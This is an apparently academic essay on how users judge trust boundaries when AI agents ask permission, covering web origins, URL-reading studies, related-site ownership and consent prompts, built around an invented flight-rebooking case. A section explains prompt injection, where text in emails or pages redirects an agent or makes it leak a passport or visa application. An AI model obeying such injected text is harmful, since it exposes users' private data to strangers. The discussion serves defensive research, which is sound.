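# Users' mental models of trust boundaries when delegating tasks to AI agents

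## Trust boundaries, and what an agent asks its user to judge

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a command line. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, describe an agent as a large language model joined to ordinary software that lets it call and run outside tools. Some agents work inside the user's own browser. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that views web pages, clicks and types much as the user would, with access to the same data.

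An agent like this gets little done without moving information: a date of birth from an inbox to a clinic's form, a receipt from a shop to an employer. Each such movement, from one source to one recipient, is a data flow. Some flows cross a trust boundary, the line between parties that may see or change something and parties that may not, and software often has no way to know where a given user would draw that line. Michael and Roesner's example is a passport. A manufacturer could build in a rule that passport details go only to recognised airlines. The rule would fail a traveller who books through a specialist agency, and it would equally fail one who never wants the details sent anywhere. So many designs hand the decision to the user in a consent prompt, a request to allow an action or a data flow. When Michael and Roesner tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026, four of them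 used such prompts at least some of the time. (The fifth, ChatGPT's agent mode, gave users no way to set permissions for its remote browser at all.)

The user's answer depends on their mental model, the working picture of a system that they use to predict what it will do. Security researchers study mental models because a sensible decision based on a wrong model can do as much damage as a careless one. People seem to base these models on what they can see of a system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they understood agents mainly in this way. There is little reason to expect people with less software experience to understand more of what an agent does out of view.

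An invented case shows how much a permission prompt can leave out. Petrel Air, whose website is petrelair.example, cancels Dana's flight, and she tells an agent to rebook it. The agent follows a link in the airline's email to a booking page at manage.seatchange.example. The page has a field for a passport number, and the agent is about to enter Dana's, which it found in an old visa application in the same mailbox. A message then appears on her screen: "Allow the agent to continue on seatchange.example?"

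### Where a browser draws the line

For decades, browsers have used addresses to keep web pages from different parties apart. They compare each page's origin, which consists of a scheme, a host and a port. In https://manage.seatchange.example, the scheme is https, which sets the protocol for the connection, and the host is manage.seatchange.example. The port is a number that identifies one service on the host, and people rarely see it because the browser fills in the usual one. Changing any of the three changes the origin. *The Web Origin Concept* (Barth, 2011), the internet standard on the subject, explains that the scheme is included because, without it, an attacker who tampered with the unencrypted page at http://example.com could use that page to access the encrypted one at https://example.com.

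To tell who is behind an address, a user has to find its registrable domain, the part that one owner registers and controls. Here it is seatchange.example. Whoever registered that name also controls manage.seatchange.example and could set up petrelair.seatchange.example at any time. Counting dots is not a reliable way to find the registrable domain. MDN's glossary entry *Site* gives the examples theguardian.co.uk, which has three parts, and bookshop.org, which has two. Google's guide for developers, web.dev, lists github.io as an ending under which separate parties hold names, so example.github.io is itself a registrable domain. Registries set their own policies, which no algorithm can work out, so browsers rely on the Public Suffix List, which people maintain by hand.

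The same-origin policy prevents content from one origin from reading or changing content from another, unless the other site permits it. *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) gives the example of a user who has attacker.com open in one tab and bank.com in another. The policy stops the attacker's page from reading the bank's page or its cookies, the small stored files a site uses to recognise a returning browser. This holds even if the attacker's page loads the bank's page in a frame.

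Origins correspond only roughly to owners. Barth describes a university where all the students publish under example.edu, each in a separate folder. Browsers treat these pages as one origin, even if the students don't trust each other. The same-origin policy also generally forbids reading from another origin but permits sending to one, because blocking all cross-origin requests would also block ordinary links.

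So the same-origin policy would never have protected the passport number. Had Dana copied the number out of her mail and typed it into Seatchange's form herself, the browser would simply have sent it. The safeguard in that case was Dana, who would at least have known what she was carrying. When an agent does the copying, she may not. (And in several of the seven agentic browsers that Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested, even the ban on reading across origins was only as strong as the agent's resistance to malicious text.)

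For privacy, as opposed to security, most browsers use the registrable domain as the boundary or plan to. *A First Look at Related Website Sets* (McQuistin, Snyder and colleagues, 2024) explains that this boundary is meant to stop anyone from linking a person's activity on facebook.com to their activity on mayoclinic.com. It does not separate eff.org from act.eff.org, because they share a registrable domain. The paper also uses an imaginary tracking service, tracker.example, to show that a site is the first party when a person visits it directly and a third party when another site embeds an advert from it. A browser that enforces the boundary gives the tracker a different set of cookies when it is a third party.

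*Privacy Principles* (2025), from the web standards body W3C, defines a first party partly by what the user understands. The first party is normally whoever decides about a page's content and data. If someone else controls part of the page, and a reasonable person "with a realistic amount of time and energy" would realise this, whoever controls that part is the first party for it. Third parties are everyone other than the visitor and the first parties the visitor expects to be dealing with. This test assumes that the visitor is looking at the page, but Dana isn't, because her agent visited it for her.

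### Prompt injection

The agent also reads content that Dana never will, and some of the people who wrote it may want to steer the agent. Prompt injection is text in that content that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction. In a harmless example, the owner of a recipe site, who has no authority to instruct visitors' agents, adds a line in small print telling AI systems to end every answer with a limerick about soup. When a visitor asks an agent for the ingredients, the agent lists them and adds the limerick.

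Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) traces the weakness to how language models work. A model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the text so far, and nothing inherent in that process separates data from instructions. Developers can train a model to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark which text is data, but the NCSC thinks it very possible that no one will ever fix the weakness completely. A malicious line in Dana's email could use the same weakness to send the agent to another booking page or make it attach the visa application.

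### Judging a flow by more than consent

Is there anything wrong with a passport number going to Seatchange? The most useful vocabulary for answering comes from Helen Nissenbaum, an information scientist at Cornell Tech, and her theory of contextual integrity. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, defines privacy as the appropriate flow of personal information. On this view there is nothing wrong with information moving, so long as the movement fits the norms of its social setting, such as medicine, schooling or finance. Five parameters describe a flow:

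- the sender
- the recipient
- the subject, meaning the person the information is about
- the type of information
- the transmission principle, meaning the terms on which it passes

A congregant may confess to a priest. If the priest repeats the confession to someone else, that is a breach, though the information is the same.

Consent is one of many transmission principles. Information is also shared in confidence, for money, or because the law requires it. Nissenbaum contrasts her theory with "notice and choice", the approach behind most website privacy notices, under which any practice is acceptable once the company has notified people and let them refuse. She points to the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data that Facebook had gathered. People objected to the lack of consent, but also to that particular recipient having the data.

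Nissenbaum wants all five parameters stated, and her research with Kirsten Martin supports this. In two large studies that gave people short invented scenarios, they found that descriptions with missing parameters are ambiguous and that different people may interpret them differently. Dana's message names the agent and loosely identifies a recipient, but it leaves out whose information is involved, what kind it is, and on what terms Seatchange gets it, so two users could press the same button and believe they had approved quite different things.

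An unfamiliar flow of information can still be acceptable. Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of established norms, then weighs the interests of the people affected, ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. Rebooking through an outside firm might easily pass this test.

The agent's own place among the five parameters is less obvious. *Privacy Cards for Surfacing Mental Models and Exploring Privacy Concerns* (2026), which used the parameters to study older adults' mental models of voice interfaces, reports a debate within the research team about how to classify the interface itself. Dana's agent is a recipient when it opens her mail and a sender when it fills in the form. A user who thinks of the agent as just a tool may overlook that it received any information.

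### Four judgements behind one button

Dana's "Allow" has to cover all of these:

1. Whose address is this?
2. Does that party belong to the airline, or act for it?
3. What will the agent carry there?
4. Does the task need it?

She can get any three right and still approve a harmful flow.

Suppose the user is wrong only about the address. She knows that Petrel Air uses a firm called Seatchange, that the agent will send her passport number, and that the new ticket requires one. But the page is at seatchange-desk.example, a domain that a stranger registered last week.

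Or she reads the address correctly, and it does belong to a real company called Seatchange. But the email was forged and the airline has never dealt with Seatchange, and she couldn't have learned either fact from the address.

Now suppose the email is genuine, the firm is the airline's contractor, and the passport number is necessary. Dana expects the agent to send only that number, but it uploads her whole visa application, including her home address, her employer and her parents' names. This can happen without an attack. *PrivacyFlow* (2026) lists sending more detail than the task requires among the typical failures in how agents share information. An agent can also expose a fact to too wide an audience, through a calendar entry or a group thread, or omit the fact but include enough context for the recipient to infer it. *Capable but Careless* (2026), which tests cooperative agents on tasks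 that require sharing some information and withholding the rest, likewise describes leaks caused by including more than the context calls for.

In the last case, nobody acts maliciously and the agent does not blunder. Dana is right about the address, the firm and the single passport number. But the box on the form was optional, and Petrel Air already has the number from her original booking, so one more company now holds it for no reason. Under W3C's rule on data minimisation, the agent would have left the box empty, because the rule allows it to transfer only what the user's goals require or what fits the user's wishes and interests.

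These judgements draw on different knowledge. Dana can identify the registrable domain by reading the address carefully, but whether its owner works for the airline depends on contracts that the address does not reveal. She cannot see what information the agent will carry unless the software shows her, and judging whether a flight change calls for a passport number takes the sort of knowledge a travel agent has. On the question of need, *Let the Agent Do It?* found that the practitioners cared about whether an action matched what they had wanted, as well as whether the agent had permission. The study recommends that permission systems keep these two questions separate, but a prompt with one button combines them.

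### Trusting a party with data, and trusting what it says

"Trust" has two meanings here. Trusting a party with data means expecting it to keep the data from others, which security engineers call confidentiality. Trusting what a party says means relying on its information being genuine and fit to act on, which they call integrity. In Barth's examples, a web page that sends a password to another address depends on that address for confidentiality, while a page that runs a script from another address depends on the script's integrity, because the script gets all the page's privileges.

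Users often trust a person or service with their information but not as a source of information, or the reverse. Dana would readily give her sister her passport number, but she would not want an agent to act on every link in the chain letters her sister forwards. She believes the weather service's forecast but doesn't want to send it her passport number.

In the rebooking, integrity is at stake first, because the agent relies on the email for the link and on the booking page for what to do next. Confidentiality is at stake only when the agent sends the number. But a failure of integrity can cause a failure of confidentiality, which is how prompt injection leads to a leak. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) argues that the attack itself violates contextual integrity, because the same five parameters can describe an action as well as a piece of data.

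Some research systems attach formal trust labels to data, which can track the two kinds of trust separately, but consent prompts often treat them as one. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes one such prompt. A web address can contain private data, and just requesting the address sends that data to whoever runs the site. OpenAI's software therefore looks up an address in an independent index of public pages before an agent opens it automatically. If the address is not in the index, the agent tries another site or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation and advises, "Make sure you trust it before proceeding."

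That warning is about a risk to confidentiality, but a user could easily take "trust it" as a question about whether the site is honest or accurate. OpenAI says the check does not guarantee that a page's content is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions, so a page that passes can open without any warning and still contain an injection. In another post, OpenAI describes a version that either shows the user the information about to be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer. Seeing that information would tell Dana what the agent is about to send, but she would still have to work out who owns seatchange.example, whether Petrel Air has anything to do with it, and whether changing a flight requires a passport number.

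## How people read web addresses and signs of site identity

The first of Dana's four judgements, whose address this is, looks like the easiest. The address itself contains the answer, and there are fixed rules for getting it out. The awkward part is that the rules mostly run from right to left. Take a nastier address than the one Dana's agent opened:

https://petrelair.example.seatchange-desk.example/rebook?airline=petrelair.example

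1. Skip "https://" and stop at the next slash. What lies between is the host, here petrelair.example.seatchange-desk.example. Whoever runs the host can put anything they like after the slash.
2. If there is an @ before that slash, drop everything up to and including it. It is only a user name for logging in.
3. Go to the right-hand end of the host and find the ending under which people register names. Here it is .example. Elsewhere it might be .com or .co.uk.
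4. Add the next piece to the left. The result is the registrable domain, seatchange-desk.example.
5. Treat everything further left as a subdomain, a label that the owner of the registrable domain makes up.

So this address belongs to someone else, even though it mentions Petrel Air twice. Albakry, Vaniea and Wolters (2020), in *What is this URL's Destination?*, compare the host to a postal address, in which the most general part comes last. To reach facebook.mobile.com, a browser first looks up "mobile" with the computer responsible for .com, then "facebook" with the computer responsible for mobile.com.

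### Readers look for a name

Albakry and her co-authors tested whether people can tell where a web address leads. In April 2017 they showed 23 addresses each to 1,929 people recruited through two crowdwork sites. For each address, they asked participants which website would open if they typed it into a browser, and how safe it would be to click on it in an email from someone they knew. The answer choices usually included both names in the address, a decoy such as Google, "the link would redirect" and "the right site is not listed".

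The addresses were deliberately easy. They all began with https, nearly all ended in .com, and none relied on misspelling. Twelve paired an organisation's name with a filler word, "mobile" or "profile". Six of those used the name as the domain, as in profile.facebook.com, and six used it as the subdomain, as in facebook.profile.com.

People got 5.2 out of 6 right on average when the organisation's name was the domain, but only 1.2 when it was the subdomain. Random guessing between the two names would have averaged 3, so people were following a rule of picking the organisation. 32.9% of participants did so every time (32.2% in the paper's results section), while only 8.3% reliably chose the domain. Half of the organisations were little known, such as a small local newspaper, and people still tended to pick them over "mobile" or "profile".

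Heavy technology use helped a little. The group the researchers call power users, who were the most likely to have programmed and to be asked for help, got 25.4% of the subdomain addresses right, compared with 15.9% for people who mainly used laptops and phones. Crowdworkers tend to be more technically skilled than the general public, so the public may well do worse.

Albakry and colleagues don't think the rule is irrational, with some justification, since most addresses that people meet contain one big name and lead to that organisation's site. Large companies also buy many of the domains that resemble their own. The rule fails mainly when someone sets out to exploit it. It then gives false comfort, because participants rated an address as safer if they thought it led to the organisation it named. They were much warier of shortened links such as bit.ly, which hide the destination, than of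 addresses that misstated it.

### Which disguises work

*Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) tested a wider range of disguises on a smaller group, 94 American crowdworkers. Participants typed their own answer for each address, and the marking was generous, with "not real paypal" counted as correct for a fake PayPal address. They identified 93% of the real addresses and 40% of the disguised ones. The table gives results for some of the disguises, with invented examples.

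| Disguise | Example | Identified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | petrelair.example | 93.0% |
| Misspelling | petrellair.example | 69.8% |
| Look-alike letters from another alphabet | petrelair.example with a Greek "ρ" for the "p" | 52.7% |
| Familiar name after the slash | seatchange-desk.example/petrelair.example | 39.8% |
| The word "secure" added | secure-petrelair.example | 36.2% |
| Familiar name before an @ | petrelair.example@seatchange-desk.example | 32.1% |
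| Familiar name as subdomain | petrelair.example.seatchange-desk.example | 31.1% |
| Very long subdomain | the same, with dozens of random characters in the middle | 25.8% |

People were fairly good at noticing an altered brand name in a web address, but bad at noticing when a correct name was in the wrong place. Spotting an altered name only requires remembering how the brand name looks, whereas spotting a misplaced one requires knowing the rules for reading an address from right to left. Most participants (69 of 94) mainly looked for an organisation, and their median score was 55.5%. The 15 who mainly looked for a domain had a median score of only 62.5%.

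Of the 94 people, 91 said it was "mostly true" or "very true" that they knew how to read a web address, but only four got every address right. One of those four wrote that telling an official link was "quite frankly easy". When Reynolds and colleagues asked how people decide whether a link is safe, the most common method was to look for https, which shows that the connection is encrypted. A fraudster can set up an encrypted connection as easily as a bank can.

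### Showing the company's name

If people look for an organisation's name, the obvious remedy is to display one that has been checked, as browsers did for years. Every https site has a certificate, a cryptographic document issued by a company called a certificate authority. For an ordinary certificate, the authority checks only that the site's operator controls the domain. For an Extended Validation certificate, it also verifies the legal entity behind the site, which costs more and can take weeks. Most major browsers used to show that entity's name beside the address, as in "PayPal, Inc. [US]".

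Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested whether seeing a site owner's name in the address bar changed what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, Google's Chrome browser hid the name from 1% of users and kept it for another 1%, with millions of installations in each group. If people were relying on the name, some should have hesitated when it disappeared, but the two groups submitted forms at almost identical rates, 43.45% of page visits with the name and 43.49% without. They also let Chrome fill in their card details about as often, downloaded about as many files and stayed about as long.

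There were two exceptions. People opened Chrome's site information panel on 0.25% of page loads when the name was visible and 0.02% when it was not, possibly because the name made a bigger target for accidental clicks. One of the twenty most visited sites with these certificates also lost about four visits per user, but that measure did not account for differences in how much people browse.

This is strong evidence that people don't miss the name. It is weaker evidence about fraud, because the people in the experiment were on genuine sites at the right addresses, where carrying on was the correct thing to do. So the Google team also ran three surveys, testing 14 design variations between them:

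- Five versions of a PayPal or HSBC login page differed only in the country code beside the company's name. Some gave Mexico, Russia or Brazil.
- Two versions used the old and new designs of Apple's Safari browser, which had replaced the company's name with the domain in green.
- Seven versions of a fake Google login page, at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com, displayed that address in different ways.

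None of the variations significantly changed how comfortable people felt logging in. No more than 8% of any group remarked on a strange country code, and one person who saw it wrote, "I never noticed the MX on a PayPal page, but it seems legit." When asked to identify the fake login page, 85% said it was Google and 13% based their answer on the address.

Even people who read the company's name could misjudge a site, because a legal name often differs from the brand that customers know. The personal finance site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc.", so a careful customer who had never heard of Intuit had a reason to leave a genuine site. (A later section covers how people work out which brands belong to which company.) The name could also give false reassurance. Thompson and colleagues describe one researcher who obtained a certificate for "Stripe, Inc." by incorporating a company of that name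 in a different state from the well-known payments firm. Another researcher obtained one for a company called "Identity Verified".

Browsers have since dropped the display, as *OpenID for European Digital Identity* (2026) recounts. The information may still help someone who actively asks for it. In focus groups for a link-checking tool described below, participants liked being told in a plain sentence that MoneyGram had verified its ownership of a domain, and one said, "that's all I need".

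### Redesigning the address

Another approach keeps the address but makes the important part stand out. The effects are mixed and mostly small. In a study by Reynolds and colleagues, participants given the display aids that browsers use, such as darker type for the host, were 61.1% accurate, compared with 56.1% for those without them. The researchers suggest the more drastic change of reversing the order of the host's parts, so that secure05b.chase.com becomes com.chase.secure05b and the owner's name comes near the front.

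In August 2020, Chrome tested a simpler address display on real users that hid everything except the host, according to the *simplified domains policy* from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. The experiment ended in June 2021 with a one-line explanation in Chromium's *Delete simplified domain experiment* that it "didn't move relevant security metrics". The design usually kept subdomains, so it would not have solved the facebook.profile.com problem.

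Volkamer, Renaud and Gerber (2016), in *Spot the phish by checking the pruned URL*, found that shortening a web address and prompting people to look at it helped them spot fraudulent sites without making them worse at recognising real ones. Mossano, Kulyk and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of URL Formatting on Users' Phishing URL Detection*, expect formatting to have even less effect in the real world than in their study. They did find what they call a preliminary effect from forcing people to focus on the address for four or five seconds.

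These findings probably differ because formatting a web address does little for people who aren't looking at it, and most people don't look at it during ordinary browsing. A consent prompt has an advantage because it interrupts the user and shows them the domain.

### Help that works, and what it costs

Two studies gave people much more than formatting, and both got large improvements.

Althobaiti, Meng and Vaniea (2021), in *I Don't Need an Expert! Making URL Phishing Features Human Comprehensible*, designed a report that describes a link using the evidence security professionals rely on. It covers how old the domain is, how popular it is, where its owner claims to be, whether the page comes up in a Google search, and whether the address uses any known tricks. They showed 153 people six addresses each. For each address, they named the company the person wanted to visit and asked whether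 the address belonged to it. People were right 93% of the time with the full report, 83% with a summary, and 65% with only the domain highlighted.

Much of the gain came from people rejecting fewer genuine sites. People with only highlighting wrongly rejected 44% of the genuine addresses, compared with 12% for those with the full report. The most striking case is fb.me, a real Facebook address, which 15% judged correctly with highlighting and 92% with the report. The evidence people found most useful also varied by address, which counts against any prompt that relies on a single cue, including the domain name.

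More than half of the report's readers misunderstood the location entry, and 30% of a large set of safe addresses triggered at least one red row. The paper gives no reading time per address, only an average of 18 minutes for the whole survey. It says the report suits people who are already suspicious of a link, and advises against interrupting their work to show it unasked. That is sensible, but nearly everyone in Reynolds's study was confident they could read an address, and people that confident may not ask for the report.

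In *URL Inspection Tasks*, Lain, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2025) had 2,673 participants in the United States, Germany and Japan play an office worker clearing an inbox of mostly genuine emails and a few fraudulent ones. After clicking a link, some participants had to stop and identify its domain by picking it from a list, highlighting it with the mouse, or typing it out. If their answer didn't match the real domain, they saw a warning but could still go ahead.

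One comparison group saw only a page that displayed the address and asked for confirmation. This is the nearest thing in the address-reading literature to an agent's consent prompt. Another group dragged the pieces of the address into place, a task that nobody could get wrong. The results for the main American study were:

| Help after clicking | Fraudulent links opened | Genuine links opened | Median time |
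|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 90.6% | – |
| Confirmation page | 57.2% | 87.9% | 3 seconds |
| Dragging pieces into place | 61.0% | 89.4% | 6–7 seconds |
| Inspection tasks | 35.0% | 82.1% | about 6–10 seconds |

Asking for confirmation helped, but more than half of the fraudulent links still got through. The tasks worked better because they revealed what people believed. On fraudulent links, roughly half of the wrong answers in the highlighting and typing tasks gave the domain of the company the fraudster was imitating, so the software could point out the mismatch.

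Typing was especially effective against misspellings. Only 17.1% of those links succeeded, compared with 79.2% when people had no help. Reynolds's participants did much better than the unaided group, catching about 70% of misspellings, probably because they had nothing to do but study addresses, while the people in this study had an inbox to clear. If so, Dana, who wants her flight rebooked, will behave more like the people clearing an inbox.

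The tasks kept their advantage in a longer American follow-up with more emails, although every group did worse. The advantage was smaller in Japan, where 57.1% of fraudulent links succeeded with the tasks and 60.7% with the confirmation page. Lain and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the Latin script matters, but their Japanese participants were also older.

An extra ten seconds matters little for a single payment, but for an agent that compares hotels on forty sites, ten seconds per site adds up to nearly seven minutes, a good part of the time the agent was supposed to save. Lain and his co-authors recommend using the tasks only occasionally, partly because people stop paying attention to interruptions they see all the time, which a later section covers.

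Refusing genuine sites may be the bigger problem. If people behaved exactly as they did in the role-play and saw 1,000 links, 10 of them fraudulent, those shown the confirmation page would avoid about 4 of the fraudulent links and refuse about 120 of the 990 genuine ones. Those given the inspection tasks would avoid 6 or 7 fraudulent links and refuse about 177 genuine ones. With no help, people would avoid 2 or 3 fraudulent links and refuse about 93 genuine ones. The real numbers would surely differ, since people in a study like this soon start to suspect everything. But because fraudulent sites are rare, even a small rise in the rate of wrongful refusals will produce more of them than frauds caught, and each one may leave the agent's task unfinished.

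### A prompt that names a domain

It seems clearly worthwhile for an agent's permission prompt to show only the registrable domain, as in "Allow the agent to send data to seatchange.example?" Software can identify that part of an address far more reliably than people can, so showing it alone spares the reader the mistake that most of Albakry's participants made. The main exception is hosting services. Microsoft owns windows.net but rents out space under it, so a prompt that showed only "windows.net" would suggest that the page was Microsoft's when it might belong to anybody.

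The shorter display may help only a little. One of the seven designs for the fake Google page showed only tinyurl.com as the address. More people expressed vague unease about the site than with the standard design (13% against 2%), but they were not significantly less comfortable, statistically, about logging in. However, they saw a convincing Google page, which an agent's user might not.

A short display also doesn't help when a fraudulent domain looks plausible. When the fraudulent domain began with the company's name, as in example-login.com, 58.3% of the links in Lain's study got past the confirmation page and 42.9% got past even the typing task. People can read such a domain correctly and still be fooled, because they can catch it only if they know the company's real domain. People also mistake real domains for fraudulent ones. In the Althobaiti study, 36% of those who had only highlighting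 to help them did so with a Microsoft login address at microsoftonline.com.

It is reasonable to expect that people reading a prompt like this will recognise a domain they use often, and that some will balk at one that looks completely out of place. Dana would probably approve petrelair.example and refuse a string of random letters, and she'd be right both times. She has little to help her judge addresses between those extremes. Most of the experiments gave people something to compare the address with, such as a named company, a familiar login page or an email from a known service, but Dana asked for a new flight without having a booking site in mind.

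Dana will probably judge by the email instead. In their follow-up study, Lain and colleagues put the same suspicious address, a long one at googleusercontent.com, into both a fraudulent email and a genuine one from a colleague. The confirmation page raised the share of people who caught the fraudulent email from 60% to 87%, but it made no significant difference with the colleague's email. Dana's agent found its link in a message that came from her airline or looked as if it did.

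## Telling which sites and apps belong to the same organisation

Even if Dana reads the prompt carefully and picks out the registrable domain, seatchange.example, she can't tell whether its owner is connected to Petrel Air, because one company can own two domains that have no words in common.

Companies have ordinary reasons for using many domains. Google's advice to web developers lists separate brands, apps and countries. It also lists domains that visitors never deal with directly, such as brandx-assets.com, which provides services to the company's other sites, and brandx-usercontent.com, which exists for security reasons. Both names follow the same pattern as example-login.com, the kind of fraudulent address that fooled many people in Lain's study.

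Two sites can also belong together without having the same owner. A hotel may use a chain's name and logo under a franchise while a local family owns the building and runs the website. An airline may hire an outside firm, possibly Seatchange, to handle rebooking and let it use the airline's colours on its pages.

### What Related Website Sets assumed

Google once built a feature of its Chrome browser on the idea that people can tell which sites belong together. Related Website Sets let some embedded sites use their ordinary cookies instead of the separate set that a third party gets. McQuistin and colleagues give the example of Times Internet, an Indian company that runs timesinternet.in and indiatimes.com. Normally, neither site could tell that the same person was visiting both unless she did something to reveal it, such as logging in to both. If the two were in one set, either could embed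 a frame from the other, the frame could request its ordinary cookies, and Chrome would hand them over without a prompt. (Safari always asks the user before making such an exception, and Firefox sometimes does.)

The feature was originally called First-Party Sets. Google's *Related Website Sets*, which announced the change of name, says the new name better reflects the feature's purpose. The new name was more accurate, because the sites in a set did not all need a common owner. Country versions of a site and behind-the-scenes service sites had to share an owner with the rest of the set, but "associated" sites needed only an affiliation that was clear to visitors, for example from shared branding or an "about" page. By March 2024, 38 of the 41 sets included at least one associated site.

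The case for the feature was that visitors can see that such sites are affiliated, and that people who know two sites are affiliated already expect them to share data. If both are true, preventing that sharing only breaks pages and makes people log in repeatedly.

McQuistin and his co-authors tested the first step in May 2024. They gave each of 30 participants links to 20 pairs of websites, five from each of four groups. Participants opened both sites, looked around, and judged whether a company or organisation connected them, without having to name it. They could skip questions or leave early, and the study collected 430 answers.

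| Pair | Answered "related" | Answered "unrelated" |
|---|---|---|
| Two sites from the same set | 72 | 42 |
| Two sites from different sets | 5 | 100 |
| A site from a set and a popular site in the same category | 8 | 104 |
| A site from a set and a popular site in another category | 7 | 92 |

People missed 42 of the 114 real relationships, or 36.8%. In 316 answers about unrelated pairs, they reported a relationship only 20 times, about 6%. When two sites were in the same set, people took about 39 seconds to decide wrongly that they were unrelated and about 28 seconds to decide correctly that they were related. This suggests that the people who missed a relationship had kept looking for one, rather than answering carelessly.

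For Related Website Sets, the harmful error was mistaking related sites for unrelated ones. Someone could read about an illness on one site without realising that Chrome let it and a related site link her visits. Mistaking unrelated sites for related ones did no harm, because Chrome would still stop them from linking her visits.

With an agent that asks for permission, however, wrongly thinking two sites are related is the worse mistake, because Dana may then send her passport number to a stranger. If she misses a real relationship, she turns away the airline's own contractor and doesn't get her flight, which is annoying but recoverable. So the 6% matters more for agents, but the study is a poor guide to it. The researchers made the unrelated pairs by combining real websites at random, so no site was designed to pass for the other's partner, as a fraudster's site would be.

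The study has other limits. The researchers advertised it on social media and at their own institutions, so the participants probably knew more about computers than most people, and the researchers expect the public to do worse. They kept only working, mainly English-language sites, which cut the list from 146 sites to 31 and left 39 related pairs. They also marked answers against Google's list, which could include associated sites with different owners, so some of the 42 misses may have been reasonable judgements about ownership. That makes the figure a less certain measure of people's skill, but the feature still has a problem, because those people wouldn't have expected the sites to share data.

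The study did not test the second step, and Nissenbaum's theory gives a reason to doubt it. A person may know that one company runs both her pharmacy and an advertising network without thinking that her prescriptions should pass between them.

### Logos, footers and names

Of the 21 participants who reported how they had recognised related sites, 14 used branding such as logos and colours, 13 used the page footer, 12 used the domain name and 10 used "about" pages or something similar. Anyone who builds a website can copy a logo or write a footer.

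Domain names are harder to fake, but they gave little indication of which sites belonged together. McQuistin and colleagues compared the name of each associated site with that of the main site in its set. Only 9.3% were identical except for the ending, like poalim.xyz and poalim.site. Some shared a word, like autobild.de and bild.de, and some had nothing in common, like nourishingpursuits.com and cafemedia.com. The code behind the pages was mostly dissimilar too, so it would also be hard to group the sites using software that compares their appearance.

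Google required every site in a proposed set to host a file listing the members, which showed that whoever proposed the set controlled all of them. A fraudster who copied an airline's logo would still fail this check, because they couldn't put a file on the airline's website. The check didn't show whether visitors could see that the sites were affiliated, so people at Google had to review that by hand.

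Google has since abandoned the feature, for reasons that had little to do with what users understood. Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* explains that the company had designed it for a browser without third-party cookies, and Chrome was now keeping them. Google's *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, from October 2025, gives low adoption as a reason for retiring a whole group of features, this one included. Google counted just 71 registered sets. The plan, as Windows Report's *Google Is Scrapping Privacy Sandbox APIs as Chrome Keeps Third-Party Cookies* described it, was to deprecate the feature in Chrome 144 and remove it by Chrome 150, versions due in January and July 2026. Chrome's users therefore got less separation between sites than Google had once intended, whether the sites were related or not. (Agent Origin Sets, a Chrome feature with a similar name that limits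 which sites an agent can use, belong to a later section.)

### Who owns the famous apps

Even with a company as familiar as Facebook, most people in one survey couldn't identify two other companies it owned. In June 2019 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 4,272 adults in the United States to pick the two from a list. *Americans and Digital Knowledge in 2019* (Vogels and Anderson, 2019) reports that 29% correctly chose Instagram and WhatsApp, while 49% weren't sure. Adults under 30 did better than those aged 65 and over by 25 percentage points.

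In a Pew Research Center survey (2023), 77% of respondents knew that Facebook had changed its company name to Meta. This doesn't show that knowledge of ownership had improved, because the question was easier and concerned a well-publicised event. Someone can know the new name without knowing that Meta also owns WhatsApp.

Many people in 2019 said they weren't sure instead of guessing, which is mildly good news because people who know they are unsure can look up the answer. A prompt that offers only "Allow" and "Deny" gives them no way to say they are unsure.

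### Apps connected to a Google account

People also give outside companies lasting access to their accounts, for example by letting Zoom add meetings to Google Calendar. *Security and Privacy Perceptions of Third-Party Application Access for Google Accounts* (Balash, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compared what people remembered granting with what was actually connected to their accounts.

In a survey of 432 people, 52% recalled giving a third-party app access to their Google account. Later, 214 of them installed a browser extension that read the list of connected apps from their account page. It found at least one app for 143 people, with a median of three and a maximum of 49. Of the 95 returning participants who had said they'd never granted such access or weren't sure, 52 had granted it.

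The survey then showed people up to three of their own apps: the oldest, the newest and one chosen at random. Of the 143 people with apps, 33% were shown at least one they could not remember authorising, and 49% were shown at least one they had not known could access their Google data. When the apps are counted separately, people remembered authorising between 74% and 81% of them.

After seeing the list, 43% of people wanted to remove at least one app, and 52% wanted to change what at least one could reach, but Google's page only let them remove an app's access completely. People mostly wanted to keep apps they found useful or had used in the past month. Some had deleted an app from their phone and were surprised that it still had access to their account. 80% said they rarely or never reviewed their connected apps, so without the survey most of these permissions would probably have stayed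 in place.

Some participants also trusted companies that connected to Google because they trusted Google. "It must be okay since it partnered with Google," one wrote, although no partnership existed. Only a handful of people volunteered this idea in answer to open questions, so the study can't show how common it is. Google's authorisation screen already included a warning to make sure you trust the named app, much like OpenAI's warning about links. Balash and colleagues conclude that the warning wasn't enough and suggest that access should expire when people stop using an app.

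### Several companies behind one assistant

A screen that asks for access to a Google account at least shows the other company's name. Assistants can make it much harder to notice that another company is involved.

Amazon's voice assistant Alexa runs "skills", small apps that Amazon or outside developers build. *Alexa, Who Am I Speaking To?* (Major, Huang and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 237 people, and 62.4% believed Amazon programmed everything Alexa said. In one video, a user gave the name "Benji" to an outside developer's bedtime story skill. Both Amazon and the developer would learn the name, but 41.4% of respondents thought only Amazon would.

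After explaining that outsiders could build skills, the researchers played more clips. The explanation didn't help much. Only 3.0% recognised that a parental controls skill, which the researchers had made, came from an outsider, and 88.6% accepted a fake message about a Wi-Fi fault as genuine. Alexa used the same voice for its own functions and for outside skills, so people judged mainly by whether a request sounded like something Alexa would do.

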